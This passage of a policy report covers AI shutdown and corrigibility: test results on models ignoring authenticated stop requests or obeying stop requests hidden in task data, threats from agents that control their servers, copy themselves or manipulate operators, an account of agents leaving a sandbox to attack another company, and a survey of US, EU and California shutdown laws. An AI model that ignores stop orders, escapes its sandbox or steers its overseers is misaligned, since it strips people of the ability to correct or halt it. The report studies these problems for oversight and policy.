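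They also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and others in which the stop request was hidden in a file or other data that the agent read during its task. Nobody entitled to stop the agent had sent the hidden requests, so the right response was to ignore them. The results for command-line tasks were:

| Model | Ignored a real stop, signature check available | Ignored a real stop, no signature check | Obeyed a hidden request |
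|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Fable 5 and Qwen were the hardest to stop with a false request, but they also often ignored real ones. Gemini was more likely to obey real requests but easier to stop with false ones. With the check available, Fable 5 complied with every real request in these tests. This supports authenticating stop orders, although the two sets of tests differed in size and in the wording of the request.

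In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the tool had confirmed the signature. In some responses, the agent put the task first or said the work was nearly finished. One stop request included a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget, and Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

A small failure rate matters more when a model runs as many instances. If 0.3 per cent of 10,000 instances ignore a typed stop, 30 keep working. If 1,000 instances each had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of ignoring it, all of them would comply only about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But instances of one model aren't independent. Given similar text, they may nearly all comply or fail together, so even with a low average failure rate, nearly all of them could ignore the same stop.

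Biyani and colleagues recorded what each model wrote and blocked any further commands, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't show that a real process would have ended. They tested only software work and goals that came from the task itself. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, though outside AI judges found the developers' sessions harder to recognise as tests than the benchmarks. The experiment didn't measure whether one instance would protect another, which Yujin Potter and colleagues studied separately in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026).

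### Does the ability to unplug a system make corrigibility unnecessary?

If people can always unplug a dangerous system, they may not need its cooperation. That argument depends on four premises:

1. Somebody notices the danger and orders a stop in time.
2. The stop works whatever the model's output.
3. It reaches every running instance and everything that the instances have started.
4. Stopping the system abruptly does little harm.

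People often fail to use a stop control that would work. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The danger from an AI agent is usually harder to see. A corrigible agent would make it easier to notice, because the agent wouldn't deceive its operators and would report a broken safety measure.

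Whether a stop works against a model that refuses it depends on who controls the machines. A refusal has no effect unless a program or a person acts on it, so the operator of a hosted model has an advantage. The failures that Biyani and colleagues measured are less alarming for anyone who can end the run without the model's cooperation.

The advantage shrinks when an agent has credentials for the servers it runs on. For example, stopping the original runs was not enough once OpenAI's agents had administrator control of a research cluster. The advantage also shrinks if a model can copy itself to machines the operator doesn't control, though researchers have so far measured this skill mainly under simplified conditions.

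A system can also influence the people who decide whether to stop it. A chatbot needs no special credentials for this, because its ordinary output goes straight to a person. Biyani and colleagues point out that their test would count an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. The second of the four conditions for corrigibility rules out such manipulation, but being able to kill the system's processes doesn't help if nobody gives the order.

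Even an operator willing to stop an agent may not know everything that has to be stopped. The furniture maker can end its agent program but miss a background script or a timer on another server. A corrigible agent would make sure that these can be stopped, and could tell staff where they are. It could also limit the harm from an abrupt stop, for example by finishing the ledger entry for the pine before it exits. The company can do this work from logs instead, but it would be slower and more likely to miss something.

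The argument for relying on unplugging alone is therefore strong for an agent that has few tools, can't control the servers it runs on, and is easy for its owner to do without. The furniture maker can make its agent fit that description fairly cheaply by withholding server credentials and retaining a human buyer. The argument is weak for an agent that manages the cloud account on which it runs. Such an agent should be corrigible, but its operator also needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation, because training may have failed to make it corrigible and the failure may go unnoticed until someone tries to stop it.

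## Who may order a stop and what the law means by shutdown

The furniture maker can stop its own agent at any time, and the model's developer can withdraw the model if its contracts allow. If neither will act, anyone else who wants the system stopped, such as a government minister or a sawmill flooded with false orders, needs a legal power to compel one of them.

Perez divides the power to stop an AI system into four parts: what can technically be stopped, who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. A statute that only requires a "stop button" covers some of the first part and leaves people to argue about the rest during an emergency.

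### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained one of the few legal definitions of an AI shutdown. It would have required developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant ending the model's training and stopping the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies, fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software.

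The developer of the furniture maker's model could have complied by halting any training run and setting the targets in all five regions to zero, then doing the same for every adapted version. It could have kept the weights on disk, because the definition covered operation and not storage. It would not have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The word "full" was therefore misleading for open-weight models, because a developer could have completed a "full" shutdown while thousands of strangers went on running the model.

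SB 1047 left the decision to the developer, who had to describe in a written safety protocol when it would shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction but could not have ordered a stop directly. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed their own means of shutting down the machines a customer used to train or run models, so a second firm could have shut down those machines if the developer refused to act.

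Newsom argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Two years later, his administration proposed a shutdown power that goes further than the one he vetoed.

### Stop buttons, withdrawal and recall

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 14(4)(e) covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a water network. Once the high-risk rules apply, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

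The person who presses the button normally works for the deployer, the organisation using the system. If a recruiter presses it, the screening tool stops ranking applicants, but the model behind the tool keeps running for its other users. Article 26(5) also requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The furniture maker's agent would probably fall outside both articles, because buying timber is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

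Under Article 93(1)(c), the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply and recall as getting the product back or disabling its use. The provider of a hosted model can do both by closing the gateway, while the provider of an open-weight model can withdraw it by taking down the download page but has no way to recall it. Neither withdrawal nor recall requires the provider to delete its own copy of the weights.

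Other countries' laws describe this power more briefly. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only at a government agency's request, as Perez notes. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities require a company to suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

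Perez studied what happens in practice when AI causes harm, using some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Two language models from rival laboratories independently coded each incident under a protocol fixed in advance. They recorded whether anything had stopped the system and who had stopped it. If nothing had, they judged whether a stop had been possible. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nothing stopped the system.

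Why a system wasn't stopped depended on the kind of harm. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to do so. For physical harms and agentic systems, the technical means to intervene was mostly missing. Giving officials the power to order a stop would help with fraud and deepfakes, but it would do little about an agent that nobody can halt.

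A system halted before it hurts anyone is much less likely to appear in a database of harms, so the 80 per cent figure is not the share of dangerous AI systems that go unstopped. A published incident report may also leave out how the incident ended, and whether a stop was "possible" is a judgement about something that didn't happen. Two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Agents that act on their own are new, so the record probably contains few of them. The difference between legal and technical gaps seems more useful than the exact percentage.

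In a second study, Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including companies' own frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. He found no American instrument written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a system already in operation, which is why the government had to use an export control against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

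### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026 to create such a power. It would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company would be covered if it met three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that contains one.
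- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The furniture maker would not be covered, because it only uses the model. Read literally, the bill's revenue test would also exempt any wholly new model until the year after its release, even though its developer and the public know least about a model when it is new. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

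The department would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down such technology". The bill does not define that last phrase. Since it lists stopping inference separately, a shutdown presumably means something more, perhaps including the end of any further training.

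A shutdown under the bill interrupts a model but cannot delete it, because a company that receives an emergency order from the government must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how it has been running. The company could therefore load the model again. Häggström's objection to archiving dangerous models could also be raised against this duty. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

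The duty to be able to stop inference may also conflict with how the military uses AI. Anthropic has told courts that it can't switch off the copies of Claude on classified networks, and the bill contains no exception for such copies. Unless the department writes an exception into its rules, Anthropic might have to build the remote switch that the Pentagon fears.

### When the government could act

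The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds, and all of them exclude red-teaming (controlled attempts to find a system's flaws) and other structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
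- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The general definition is much wider and does not require any harm. A lawyer could argue that it covers an office agent that deletes its owner's e-mail against instructions. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

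The power is also narrower than its supporters suggest, because the Secretary must first find that an incident has already occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describing a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only among the matters the department must consider when it writes rules for companies.

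An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and orders the company to act.
2. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the weights and records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department checks compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review, and it reports the incident to Congress.
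4. Within 48 hours of the order, the company may petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
5. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and the department would get no direct access to its servers. The power therefore relies on penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller maximum penalty would exceed that revenue, but a much larger company might find it cheaper to pay for a while than to comply.

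Another clause weakens the duty to maintain a working switch. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore escape a penalty by repairing it three weeks later. The bill also doesn't require drills, though the department could add them by rule. An annual test would probably do more than a larger fine to ensure the switch works.

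### Whether the bill fits the incidents behind it

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both in the summer of 2026. The bill probably would not have covered either event.

The attack began in a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill might still cover the attack, because the testing arguably ended when the agents left their sandbox and broke into another company's computers, and because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell. A court might accept either argument, but a company that received an order could contest both.

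Timing is a bigger problem. OpenAI did not trace the agents to its own models until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Until then, the Secretary would not have known which company to give the order to. An order could have protected OpenAI's own research cluster only if somebody had traced the agents sooner. The bill's reporting rule would not have ensured this, since it gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

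The Fable 5 case fits even less well. The complaint was about a jailbreak, and nobody alleged that the model had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or killed anyone. Officials could have argued that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer never intended, though in that case the goal is the user's. If the bill had been law in June, the government would probably still have used the export control.

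### Status and rival proposals

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill. Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also backed a kill switch requirement at an event on 8 October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Democrats won both chambers in November and elected Lieu chair of their House caucus, which improves the prospects of a new version. But in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain while control of the government is divided between the parties.

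Other proposals would stop different things:

| Proposal | When it would apply | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | Some or all use of a deployed system |
| FRONTIER Act | When there is a catastrophic risk | Depends on the emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act (outline only) | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger | The dangerous model |
| California's recommendations | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control | The dangerous model, by the least restrictive means |
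| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules in place | Training, modification and new releases |

The FRONTIER Act comes from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Act's emergency authority depends on a catastrophic risk, with 50 or more deaths or serious injuries among the thresholds. That threshold is higher than Lieu's, but officials could act on a risk before an incident occurs. As introduced, the Act would also prevent states from imposing some duties on AI developers, but on 19 November Trahan outlined a change that would keep stronger state laws.

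The outline of the SAFE AI Act, which three other representatives released the same day, leaves its trigger vague. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither "serious and immediate danger" nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence officials would need. This is a fair criticism of an outline, although no list of evidence could cover every dangerous model. A practical compromise would name some events that always qualify, such as a model copying its weights outside the company, and require written reasons in any other case.

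California's plan comes from an expert panel that Newsom appointed. It would let state officials order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and the state would lift it once the imminent danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The federal bill doesn't require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and it has no rule for resuming operation. The California recommendations have no legal force unless the state legislature acts on them.

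The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause AI development. During the pause, companies could not train or modify advanced systems or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause itself would not switch off a model already on sale, so the furniture maker's agent could go on buying timber.

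### Clear authority and the risk of misuse

The sponsors argue that no law requires AI developers to keep a working way to intervene, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. It also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down. The poll is evidence of political support, but voters who favour a shutdown capability may disagree about who should control it.

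Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the power would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack supports him. In the suspension of Fable 5, however, a government order took the model away from every customer on the day it arrived, because officials knew which company to call. A shutdown order can be quick against a known model at a company that obeys, but it is of little use against an attacker nobody has identified.

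Thierer is more worried about misuse. He thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse the power or create unforeseen problems. He also raises free speech concerns, since a chatbot is a means of communication. Reason compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly over similar fears.

The bill offers some protection against this by limiting who can issue an order, requiring a report to Congress and allowing an appeal to a court. Compared with the unpublished export control used in June, the bill would restrain officials as well as empower them. But it would not repeal the export laws, so officials could still use those to avoid the new procedure. The loss-of-control trigger is also defined loosely enough to give a hostile administration an excuse for a shutdown. Congress could reduce both risks by narrowing that definition, making each order expire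 after a few days unless a court extends it, and stating that no other law authorises a shutdown of this kind.

Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal standard and stop competing to exceed it. This objection resembles Newsom's to SB 1047, but it seems weaker here because Perez found no leading AI developer whose safety framework provides for halting a model already running. A legal minimum would require more than those frameworks do, even if companies stopped competing to exceed it. Thierer's concern that American rules don't bind Chinese developers is harder to answer. The bill could stop a Chinese model that a covered company hosts, but not one running on servers in China.

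In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who decides, because it names the Secretary of Homeland Security. It is vague about what gets shut off, because it doesn't define "shut down", and about when, because one of its triggers could cover anything from a deleted inbox to a stolen model.

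### When other people depend on the system

An order to stop a popular model also disrupts the work of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a hospital uses the furniture maker's model to draft 2,000 discharge letters a day, saving a doctor ten minutes on each. Without it, the hospital needs about 333 more hours of doctors' time every day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. A water company that relies on the model to schedule its pumps may have a worse problem if the engineers who used to do this have left. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses built on one model.

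These costs affect how sure officials need to be before they act. In money alone, a stop is worth ordering if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm that the stop would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose the harm would be $1 billion and a shutdown costs users $50 million a day. The bill's reconsideration process can take seven days, so a mistaken order that lasted until the end of it would cost $350 million. Officials should then act only if they think the danger is at least 35 per cent likely. If users had backups that could do four-fifths of the work, the cost would fall to $70 million, and officials could act at 7 per cent. These figures are invented, and deaths do not convert neatly into dollars, but they show that good backups allow the government to act on weaker evidence.

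SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider that risk earlier, when it writes its rules. The department must also consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but it does not have to impose requirements on either point. The section on emergency orders does not mention infrastructure, though officials could consider it when deciding what is proportionate.

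A more selective stop avoids some of the harm. If the danger comes from a group of criminals using the model, the company can suspend their accounts and leave the hospital's alone. That doesn't work if the model itself is acting against its developer's intentions, because the hospital's instances run on the same weights. An earlier version may have the same fault. Another company's model is a safer substitute, but its servers may not have room if thousands of customers switch at once.

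Perez therefore recommends planning for backups that do not use AI. For a hospital, that could mean a paper procedure and enough staff who have practised it. Developers can't provide this for their customers, so a duty to maintain it would have to fall on the hospitals, utilities and other essential services themselves. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets a precedent in finance by requiring banks to have an exit strategy for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Such a backup costs money every year, and much of the saving from AI comes from no longer paying the people who would staff it. Few organisations are likely to keep those people on unless a law or an insurer requires it.
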